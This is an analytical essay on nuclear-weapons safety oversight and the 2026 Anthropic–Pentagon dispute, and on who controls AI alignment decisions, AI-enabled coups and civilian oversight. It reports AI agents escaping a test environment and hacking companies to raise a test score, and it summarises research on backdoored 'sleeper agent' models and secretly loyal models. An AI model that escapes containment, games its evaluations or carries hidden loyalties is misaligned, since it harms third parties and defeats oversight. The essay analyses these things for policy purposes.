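Secret organizations divide information into compartments, which can keep a warning from the people who need it. Chernobyl's operators are the clearest case, but it also happened to Peurifoy at Sandia, who was helping to design American bombs without access to many reports of accidents involving them. After his promotion in 1973 he read all the reports, and they alarmed him enough to start his campaign.

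Secrecy also makes it easier for an organization to be the judge of whether what it builds is safe. The armed service that would use a weapon chaired the groups that studied its safety, and most members were usually officers or civilians who reported to that service. (The NSA's role in AI testing raises a related problem, because one director both sets the threshold and applies it.) Drell's panel wanted a "red team" to look for faults in each weapon. Its members would come from the weapons laboratories and the military, but none could have helped develop that weapon, and they could take unresolved disputes directly to cabinet secretaries. The panel also wanted officials to require proof that a weapon was safe, rather than accept a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

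Independence is possible inside a secret laboratory. Stan Spray, who ran the tests on burned circuit boards, reported to Sandia's senior managers rather than to the designers, and he thought that was why they listened to him. But he and Peurifoy could persuade only people who had clearances. The Union of Concerned Scientists could attack the emergency cooling rules because the Idaho tests were not classified. No outside group could examine the SRAM-A, and an engineer who took the evidence to one would have risked prison. Drell told Congress in 1990 that "there was no effective way to pull that concern up to the top".

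Secrecy was not the only cause, since modifying old weapons was expensive and open organizations ignore engineers too. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could make its rocket seals fail, and seven people died. But a public commission explained the cause within five months, whereas the first full international correction of the Chernobyl story took six years.

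### What the secret laboratories got right

Sandia, a secret laboratory, developed the strong and weak links and the coded locks. Its work on an earlier safety device also helped to produce the clean room, now essential for making computer chips. Its engineers could act quickly when they had the authority. In 1962 they discovered that radio waves might set off a safety component in one type of bomb, and the government immediately put those bombs into storage. The same year, after four bombs were found with their switches in the armed position, the Sandia engineer Paul Souder spent seven months tracing the fault to a loose nut in an aircraft's wiring. Stevens notes that the Defense Department did not count the incident as an accident.

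No American nuclear weapon has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. The physicist Kidder called this part of the record "perfect" in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, his reply to questions from Congress in 1990. The record is evidence that the designs and crews were good, but it cannot show that the risk was anywhere near as low as one in a million. The Defense Department counts 32 serious accidents with nuclear weapons. If each had carried a 9 per cent chance of a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would have been 0.91 to the power of 32, or about 5 per cent. Some of the accidents involved bombs without their nuclear cores, so fewer than 32 are evidence about this risk.

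By the mid-1990s most of the problems that Drell's panel had raised were gone. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* reported that every weapon the United States planned to keep under its latest arms treaty with Russia was fully protected against an accidental nuclear explosion. It attributed much of the improvement to the retirement of other weapons. Peurifoy's campaign had helped to remove the most dangerous ones, but many others were retired because the Cold War was over and the armed forces no longer needed them.

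## Who would decide how AI systems are aligned

Sandia's engineers agreed that a nuclear bomb should explode only when the president wanted it to, but people disagree about how an AI model should behave. If a model helps an intelligence agency search through Americans' messages, the agency may think the model is working properly while a civil liberties lawyer thinks it is dangerous. Alignment therefore involves choices about values as well as engineering, and who makes those choices depends largely on who controls frontier AI.

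### Five decisions

Alignment decisions fall into five groups:

1. the values and limits that developers train into a model
2. the uses that the model or its maker refuses
3. the evidence of safety that developers need before training or releasing it
4. who sees the test results
5. who can order a stop

At present companies make most of these decisions for the models they sell to the public. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution, and no official has to approve how it trains them. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), an appeals court ruling on the company's dispute with the military, this training teaches Claude to balance helpfulness against avoiding harm and to respect privacy and political freedom. Anthropic also trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.

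Companies have less control over models on classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the same dispute, describes one such arrangement in unusual detail. Since March 2025 the Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude made for national security work. Anthropic trains each model and hands it over, and the department and its cloud providers then test it without Anthropic's supervision. Anthropic cannot see the military's requests or the risk scores a monitor gives them, and it cannot alter or switch off a model once the military is using it.

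Before its dispute with Anthropic, the department decided whether a model was good enough to use, saw the results and could stop using it. Anthropic kept control of training. It also had a usage policy, but this was only a contractual promise that the company had no technical means of enforcing.

| Decision | Public models now | Classified partnership | Single state project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values and limits in training | The company | The company, with pressure from its customer | The project's director, under the president |
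| Refused uses | The company, through training and terms of service | Company and officials bargain; officials now insist on every lawful use | The president and government lawyers |
| Evidence of safety | The company; the NSA sets a hacking threshold for voluntary review | The company before delivery, the department before use | The project's own staff, under secret standards |
| Who sees results | The company, some government testers, and the public if the company publishes | Officials and company staff with clearances | Officials with clearances and some members of Congress |
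| Who can order a stop | The company; the Commerce Department has done so through export controls | The department for its own copies; the company for future versions | The president |

The last column is a guess based on the atomic energy programme and Aschenbrenner's proposal. Congress could write different rules for a state project, as it did for the Atomic Energy Commission.

### How the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic

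Anthropic's usage policy for military customers allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, did not object to these limits at first. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 its AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

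That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine millions of these records into a profile of each person.

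On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts. By then a second source of friction had arisen. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, apparently the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael said this raised concern that the company might disable its software. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude.

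Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the department or the department's affiliates. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions, though he never did. The two threats contradicted each other, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

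Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from the cloud providers that run its models, because they also sell to the military. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

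Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In San Francisco it challenged the designation made under a 2010 law, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a national security system, maliciously add features to it or "otherwise subvert" it. The other case concerned a broader 2018 law, which covers the same risk from "any person" and replaces "subvert" with "manipulate". Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

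Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. She relied largely on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation said the risk had grown as the company became hostile "through the press". Nobody had called Anthropic a supply chain risk during the two years it had worked under the same limits.

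Lin also held that the 2010 law did not apply to the company, because she read it as covering secret sabotage rather than open disagreement about a contract. Michael's memo had warned of back doors, but government lawyers backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. They also conceded that Hegseth had no legal power to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. The law required him to consider milder measures, and Lin found no sign that he had. Department rules called for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

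The D.C. Circuit had already been more sympathetic to the government, refusing in April to suspend the other designation while the case went on. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing financial harm to one company against interference with the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

On 25 September the court upheld that designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product without intending harm. The court accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions, but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. CCIA is a technology trade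 association that supported Anthropic in court.

Anthropic said it had no remote switch. Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also noted that Claude had refused requests from government users more than once. Lin had given little weight to one such incident, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, because the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem.

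The two courts disagreed most plainly about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for Anthropic's views on AI regulation. Both explanations could be partly true. But Lin's account of the events of 27 February is more convincing, because a refusal to sign a contract does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop unrelated companies from buying Claude. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing the narrower order that followed.

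Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage, it should mean something similarly hostile and deceptive. In her view, the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

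ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Lin's decision remained in effect alongside the appeals court's ruling. The government can therefore bar Claude from the military's own systems and from contractors' military work, but Hegseth's wider boycott has no legal force.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it meant. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels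 Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because the court has overturned rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

The majority's reasoning applies to every developer, not just Anthropic, because they all shape their models through training and so "manipulate" them in the court's sense. The department must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary for national security, but the judges deferred heavily to it on that question. An official who dislikes the values a company has trained into its model now has a legal argument for treating those values as a security risk.

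### Whether vendors should set military limits

Hegseth's post about "unelected tech executives" had a serious argument behind its insults. Voters can remove a president and Congress can cut off money for a weapon or a war, but nobody elected Amodei. A company that sells the army a truck does not get to decide where soldiers may drive it. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view. The majority acknowledged that AI involves competing risks but said that the president and the secretary must balance them.

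Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. An officer defending a ship from incoming missiles could not wait for a company to answer the phone. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to such uncertainty. A company that has refused two uses may also refuse a third later. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

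These are good reasons for the military not to depend on a supplier whose limits it rejects, but they justify little more than buying from someone else. Anthropic had offered to help the department change suppliers, and both sides agreed that the department could choose its own suppliers. The government's remaining worry was that contractors might use Claude in work for the military. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the judges that Hegseth had a legal duty to look for a less drastic remedy.

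The argument about elections also favours Congress more than it favours the secretary. A clause permitting every lawful use leaves the limits to the law, which government lawyers are usually the first to interpret, often in secret. From 2006 the NSA collected records of most Americans' phone calls with the approval of a secret court. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had never authorized it. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, Anthropic would have had no grounds to refuse to help with the programme during those years.

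Even fewer laws limit autonomous weapons. A Defense Department directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the defense secretary can rewrite it without Congress's approval. If Congress passed limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have much less reason to insist on them in a contract.

Lasswell might have been surprised that an elected president and his civilian appointees demanded fewer limits, while a group of retired senior military officers filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defence secretary, and other former security officials later urged the full court to rehear the case. This split fits the 1962 version of Lasswell's garrison-state theory, in which civilians can be more militarized than soldiers.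 However, retired officers are freer to object than serving ones.

### Whether one state project would be safer

Anthropic could refuse because it had other customers, and the department could accept the refusal because it had other suppliers. A single state project would remove both alternatives, though its supporters think this would be worth it.

Some people favor merging the leading American laboratories, partly because a company that delays a model for more safety tests may lose customers to a rival that does not. After a merger, the laboratories' managers would no longer have to worry about each other. A merged project could also put its best security staff in a few buildings, and the president would have one place to call when a model looked dangerous.

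How long the project could pause depends on the American lead. If Chinese developers are three months behind, a project that stops for six months to fix a model may fall behind them. Pooling the companies' computers might lengthen the lead, but the project would probably also convince Beijing to try harder. The effect on security is also uncertain, because a single project is easier to guard but a much better target. The Manhattan Project had strict security, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked on it, still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

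Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weighed these effects in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They thought a merger could reduce racing among Western developers, but they were unsure whether it would improve security or slow the race with China. They tentatively opposed merging, mainly because it would concentrate so much power.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They argue that a government racing to build superintelligence for national security would make itself less secure. They start from two assumptions used to justify a race, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to protect themselves. If both are true, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded, much as Hendrycks and his co-authors argue. Superintelligence would also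 be hard for its builders to control, and if they did control it, they could use it against their own country's democratic institutions.

Katzke and Futerman describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too, and races only because it expects to be betrayed. Inspections or other evidence of restraint can solve a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Whether the AI race is a trust dilemma depends on what leaders believe. A president who thinks his own scientists can control superintelligence, and that China will not dare to attack, faces something closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

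A private race can also alarm Beijing, but a project run by the Defense Department would remove any doubt about its purpose. Truman's 1950 announcement of the hydrogen bomb programme had a similar effect on Beria.

A state project would harm safety mainly by removing outside critics. If its standards were secret, the project would be judging its own work, as nuclear weapons officials did. Openness mattered a great deal in the Anthropic dispute. The government filed its whole record of the decision on the public docket, so Lin could see how thin the evidence was, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. In a state project, the record would probably be classified, and there would be no rival laboratory whose employees could file a brief.

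### AI and coups

Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and this has often saved governments from coups. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but the commandos they ordered to storm the Russian parliament refused. The coup collapsed within three days.

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and police, a small group controlling them would no longer need those people's cooperation. They describe three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace staff with AI openly loyal to him. Someone inside a laboratory could secretly train a model to serve him, and that loyalty could spread to every system built from it. Or a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to plan a coup or hack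 the armed forces.

Lasswell thought the rulers of every garrison state would be limited by their need for workers to cooperate. Obedient machines would remove that limit, and rulers would have less need to keep anyone else content.

Researchers have built simple versions of AI models with secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure computer code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove this behavior. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a model with a concealed aim. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the aim, and the team that could only ask it questions did not. Outsiders with no access to a secret project would be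 in a worse position than that fourth team, because they could not even question the model.

A private company's chief executive could also attempt any of this, so keeping AI private is not a complete defence. But a company would face rivals with similar models and a government with an army. A single state project would face neither check, unless Congress and the courts kept some power over it. The danger is also some way off, because armed forces adopt technology slowly and AI would have to replace a great many people before their refusal to cooperate stopped mattering. The rules for a state project would have to be set much earlier.

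### Safeguards for a single project

Davidson and his co-authors advise governments to avoid a single AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks, and to protect it against coups if they build one. They want developers to train models not to help with coups, and to write the same rule into government contracts. Several independent groups would test whether they could make the models break that rule. Auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, the training data and the code. The project would have to report what its models can do and how it is using its computers, and it would share its best models with several independent bodies so that no small group had sole access to them.

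They propose buying AI for the armed forces from several suppliers and making sure that nobody can command enough AI systems to stage a coup. They also want Congress to hire its own technical experts so that members understand the project well enough to question it.

Sharing models with other bodies conflicts with the best argument for a single project, that fewer people could leak or steal anything. Giving courts and congressional committees secure access would create less risk of leaks and theft than giving it to other companies, but the Atomic Energy Commission's experience suggests that a committee with access may simply ask for more weapons. The rule against helping with coups has fewer drawbacks, because it takes nothing away from a lawful president and the project could publish it without revealing how its models work.

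Training a model to refuse illegal orders is the kind of limit that the government objected to in 2026. Such a model has to judge which orders are illegal, and it will sometimes be wrong. Military commanders already accept this risk with human soldiers, who have a duty to refuse plainly unlawful orders. But Hegseth's insistence that suppliers must never hold a veto suggests that his department would resist building one into the models.

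### What Anthropic has proposed

Congress could settle several of the five decisions without a state project. Anthropic and its chief executive have made two quite different proposals for this.

Politico published Anthropic's confidential draft bill on 16 October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Outside evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic called "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Safety advocates thought the draft was weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

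Amodei asked for much more the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause.

The proposals differ most in who can order a stop and when. The leaked bill would require officials to prove an emergency to a judge, and by the time a catastrophe is imminent it may be too late to act. Amodei's plan would let officials intervene during training, when they would know less about the model's capabilities but could still prevent it from being built. Court approval would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one it received in June. A power to block training needs some similar protection,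 because an official could otherwise use it to punish a company, as Lin found Hegseth had done with the supply chain law.

Outsiders would know far more than they do now if evaluators inside the laboratories could publish their results or report to Congress. If the evaluators needed clearances and reported only to the NSA, the plan would inform security officials more than the public. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. That worry is reasonable for tests that only large companies can afford. Both proposals would leave companies to choose their models' values.

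### What would move each decision

Control over military uses of AI is already moving to security officials. If the full D.C. Circuit leaves the September ruling in place, most suppliers will probably accept every lawful use without resisting, because avoiding the label matters more to them than the principle. If the court reverses the ruling, companies could refuse more safely, but the department would still find others willing to sign. Only a law from Congress would set limits that apply to all suppliers.

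The theft of a leading model's weights would change who sees safety results more than any other event. Officials would probably respond by requiring security clearances for staff who work on the most capable models, and companies would then publish less. The rules the NSA has proposed for cryptography would be an early sign of such restrictions, particularly if they became binding and officials extended them to subjects such as biology.

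A serious cyberattack carried out with an American model would probably make release review compulsory. The NSA would likely run the reviews, since it already has the benchmark and the staff. The NSA would be a less obvious choice after an accident in which a model deceived its developers, because its benchmark does not measure deception. A civilian office would then have a better chance of setting the standard of evidence.

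In a war with China over Taiwan, the president would be more likely to forbid AI companies to stop development than to order them to stop. The June memorandum already requires suppliers to get approval before switching off or weakening systems that the military depends on. In a war, officials could extend that rule to a company that wanted to delay its next model because of a failed safety test.

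The values that AI systems are trained to hold would probably be the last thing to come under government control, because so far American officials have mostly asked for fewer limits and have not tried to write their own constitution for the models. A merger of the laboratories would give officials that control at once. Without a merger, they are more likely to gain it through a contract. Government lawyers told Lin that whatever rights a contract gave the department, Anthropic could still secretly alter a model's behaviour in advance, and the D.C. Circuit also traced the risk to training. An official who believes this will not be satisfied with an "all lawful uses" clause and would naturally next demand a say in how the company trains the military's models.

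## What kept civilian oversight alive, and whether it could work for AI

Officials who wanted a say in how companies train AI models would face some of the same opponents American security officials faced in the Cold War. Resistance to taxes and conscription kept the state smaller, and young physicists stopped the army's atomic energy bill in 1945. After that, the security services were checked mostly by judges, congressional investigators, reporters and a few people who leaked secrets or refused to take part. They won important cases, but often years after the harm had begun. AI companies now replace their best models every few months, so oversight that takes years may be of little use.

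### The steel mills

In April 1952, during the Korean War, 560,000 steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so a few hours before it was due to begin, he ordered the commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies obeyed under protest and sued. A trial judge ruled for them on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended the order the same day. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 against Truman, and he gave the mills back.

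In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), Justice Hugo Black wrote that taking private property to keep production going was "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The Defense Production Act then allowed some seizures, but the government admitted it had not met the conditions and called one of the procedures too cumbersome for the crisis.

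This ruling is the best protection AI companies have against a president who simply takes one over. The Act's seizure powers have since expired, so a president would have even less law to rely on than Truman had. But Black wrote that Congress could certainly authorise such a taking. Export controls, priority orders and supply chain designations all rest on laws Congress has passed, so a company fighting one of them usually has to argue about a statute's wording. Anthropic waited almost six months for a trial judge's main ruling on one of its two designations, and then lost its case against the other.

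It also helped the steel companies that Truman acted publicly. He issued a written order and reported it to Congress the next morning. When the government privately requests a pause in research, as the NSA reportedly did in 2026, a judge has no order to strike down.

### Secret evidence against an engineer

William Greene was general manager of a Maryland company that made flight simulators and rocket launchers for the navy. In April 1953 the navy secretary withdrew his access to secret information without a hearing, and the company had to dismiss him. Greene had earned $18,000 a year, and the best job he could then find, as an architectural draftsman, paid $4,400.

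Most of the accusations concerned his former wife and her communist friends in the 1940s. Officials also cited against him his investment in a radio station, which he said he made because he liked classical music, and his attendance at a dinner where several Supreme Court justices were also present. The board that heard his appeal relied on informants he could not question.

Greene won his case in the U.S. Supreme Court, *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), more than six years after he lost his job. The justices decided only that neither Congress nor the president had authorised a programme that ended people's careers on secret evidence. President Eisenhower gave that authorisation in February 1960, in an order that let accused people question witnesses but made exceptions for confidential informants. In 1961 the Court allowed a navy commander to bar, without a hearing, a cook named Rachel Brawner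 from the gun factory where she worked. Greene was still seeking compensation in *Greene v. United States* (1964), almost eleven years after his dismissal.

Few frontier AI researchers need a security clearance yet, but the rules the NSA has proposed for cryptography would require some of them to get one. A researcher who lost a clearance would have a weak legal case, because the Supreme Court has since held that nobody has a right to one. Even a researcher who won after six years would return to a very different field.

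### The Pentagon Papers

Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon official, had helped write a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. It ran to 47 volumes, and the Defense Department made only 15 copies. It showed that by September 1964, while President Lyndon Johnson was campaigning for election as the candidate of restraint, his administration had concluded that it would need to bomb North Vietnam.

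Kobrick (2019), in *The Pentagon Papers in the Federal Courts*, recounts that Ellsberg began photocopying the study in 1969 and gave excerpts to several anti-war members of Congress. None would release it. In March 1971 he gave copies to a reporter at the New York Times, which published its first article on 13 June. Two days later a judge ordered the paper to stop publishing while he considered the government's case.

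On 30 June 1971 the U.S. Supreme Court let publication continue, again by 6 votes to 3. It held in *New York Times Co. v. United States* that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying censorship in advance.

The ruling protected the newspapers but not Ellsberg, whom prosecutors charged with theft and espionage. A judge dismissed the charges in May 1973, after learning that a White House team had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist and that the FBI had illegally recorded his conversations. A jury might well have convicted Ellsberg if officials had obeyed the law.

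Reporters already do similar work on AI, such as revealing the NSA's request to pause research. A newspaper that obtained a secret safety assessment could probably print it. Working instructions for a cyberattack would be a harder case, closer to the hydrogen bomb article that a judge blocked for six months in 1979. A leaker takes a much greater risk than the newspaper, especially if the material is classified.

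### Programmes that Congress did not know about

In 1956 the FBI began COINTELPRO, a group of secret programmes to disrupt political movements. The name was short for "counterintelligence program", which the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) called a misnomer. FBI agents spread false stories about activists, and in 1964 the bureau sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as an attempt to make him kill himself.

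Burglars exposed COINTELPRO before Congress did. On 8 March 1971, eight opponents of the Vietnam War broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania. They sent the files to newspapers and to two members of Congress, who returned them to the FBI. The Washington Post published its first article on the files on 24 March. Five weeks later the FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, formally ended the programmes, though he still allowed for similar operations case by case. The FBI never caught the burglars, and most of them kept their role secret for more than 40 years.

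In January 1975, after newspapers reported that the CIA had spied on Americans, the Senate created a committee under Senator Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies. *Recollections from the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA* (Snider, 1999) describes how the committee assigned the NSA investigation to Snider and one colleague. Snider was a 30-year-old lawyer with no experience of foreign intelligence.

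The Church Committee found that three telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since August 1945, in an operation called SHAMROCK. In the operation's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 messages a month. According to the committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the companies' own lawyers had warned in 1945 that the arrangement would be illegal in peacetime. The companies asked the attorney general to protect them from lawsuits, and he apparently promised to. Officials repeated such assurances in 1947 and 1949 but said they could not bind later administrations. The committee found no evidence that the companies asked again in the operation's remaining 26 years. The agency was using Americans' telegrams, but the companies apparently never checked whether it was.

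The AI companies that reportedly paused their code-breaking research resemble the companies in SHAMROCK in one respect, because a few firms reached an understanding with the NSA that outsiders could not see. But pausing research breaks no law, and it did not reduce customers' privacy. SHAMROCK is more useful as a warning of what might happen if the understanding lasts for decades and nobody asks what it has come to cover.

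The defence secretary ended SHAMROCK in May 1975, and Church revealed it to the public that November. In October 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which requires officials to get a warrant from a special court before wiretapping people in the United States for foreign intelligence. The court meets in secret and usually hears only the government's side. From 1979 to 2012 it refused 11 of about 33,900 applications. Its defenders reply that judges often make officials correct weak applications first. But from 2006 the court also approved the mass collection of Americans' phone records.

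Congress also created permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. They can question the NSA about its AI testing, but they have no similar standing right to know what AI companies find. Any committee can subpoena documents if its majority agrees. In August 2026, 51 House Democrats sent two letters pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to explain how their AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, according to *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Democrats also called for hearings, which they could not order because they were in the minority.

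### How long each remedy took

The delays consisted of the years before the public knew what was happening and the time it then took to act.

| Case | Hidden from the public | From exposure to remedy | New AI models in the whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | Not hidden | 55 days, to the ruling | 1 |
| Greene's clearance | Dismissal not hidden, evidence secret | 6 years 2 months, to the first ruling | 37 |
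| Pentagon Papers | 6 years 9 months, from September 1964 | 17 days, to the right to publish | 41 |
| COINTELPRO | 14 years 7 months | 5 weeks, to its formal end | 88 |
| SHAMROCK | 30 years 3 months | 2 years 11 months, to the 1978 law | 199 |

The last column assumes one new model every two months, which was roughly OpenAI's pace in the second half of 2026, with GPT-5.6 in July, GPT-6 Astra by early September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Some new versions change little, so the technology would have advanced less than the column suggests. But a flaw in one model can pass to its successors, especially if that model helps build or train them, so a late remedy might have to cover many models at once.

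Once people knew the facts, the remedy usually came within weeks or a few years. Greene's case took longest, and it was the only one in which the evidence stayed secret even during the legal proceedings. For AI, getting the facts sooner to someone outside the government and the company would therefore help more than speeding up the courts.

### Universities and scientists who refused

During the Vietnam War, students and some professors tried to end secret research on campus. In April 1969 protesters occupied a Stanford laboratory that did classified electronics work. The university then phased out classified research on campus and in 1970 separated from the Stanford Research Institute, which did much of its military work. MIT gave up the laboratory that designed guidance systems for the navy's nuclear missiles but kept Lincoln Laboratory, which also worked for the military.

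These decisions kept secrecy away from students but stopped very little military research. The institute and the missile laboratory carried on as independent organisations with many of the same staff. A university that refused classified AI work would have even less effect, because companies build nearly all frontier models and universities cannot afford the computers needed to build them.

Employees are in a stronger position than universities. In 2018 about 4,000 Google workers signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire, but other companies took over the work. In 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

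The campaign against testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere achieved more. The chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists in January 1958. The State Department had earlier denied him a passport, and in 1960 a Senate subcommittee threatened him with contempt for refusing to name the people who collected signatures. In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop such tests. The Cuban missile crisis probably did more than the petition to bring about the agreement, but the scientists had helped make fallout a public issue.

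They could do so because fallout did not stay secret. Researchers in St. Louis needed no government documents to measure radioactive strontium in baby teeth that families mailed in. Outsiders can likewise test an AI model that is on sale, but not one that a company or an agency uses only internally.

### Warnings from inside the AI companies

A major AI incident in 2026 became public partly because it harmed other companies. A break-in had been reported at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and on 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents were responsible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies to raise their score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman said OpenAI had paused training because of the incident.

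A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to create tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The letter had 1,134 signatories by the first day, and Willison quotes a later count of 1,324.

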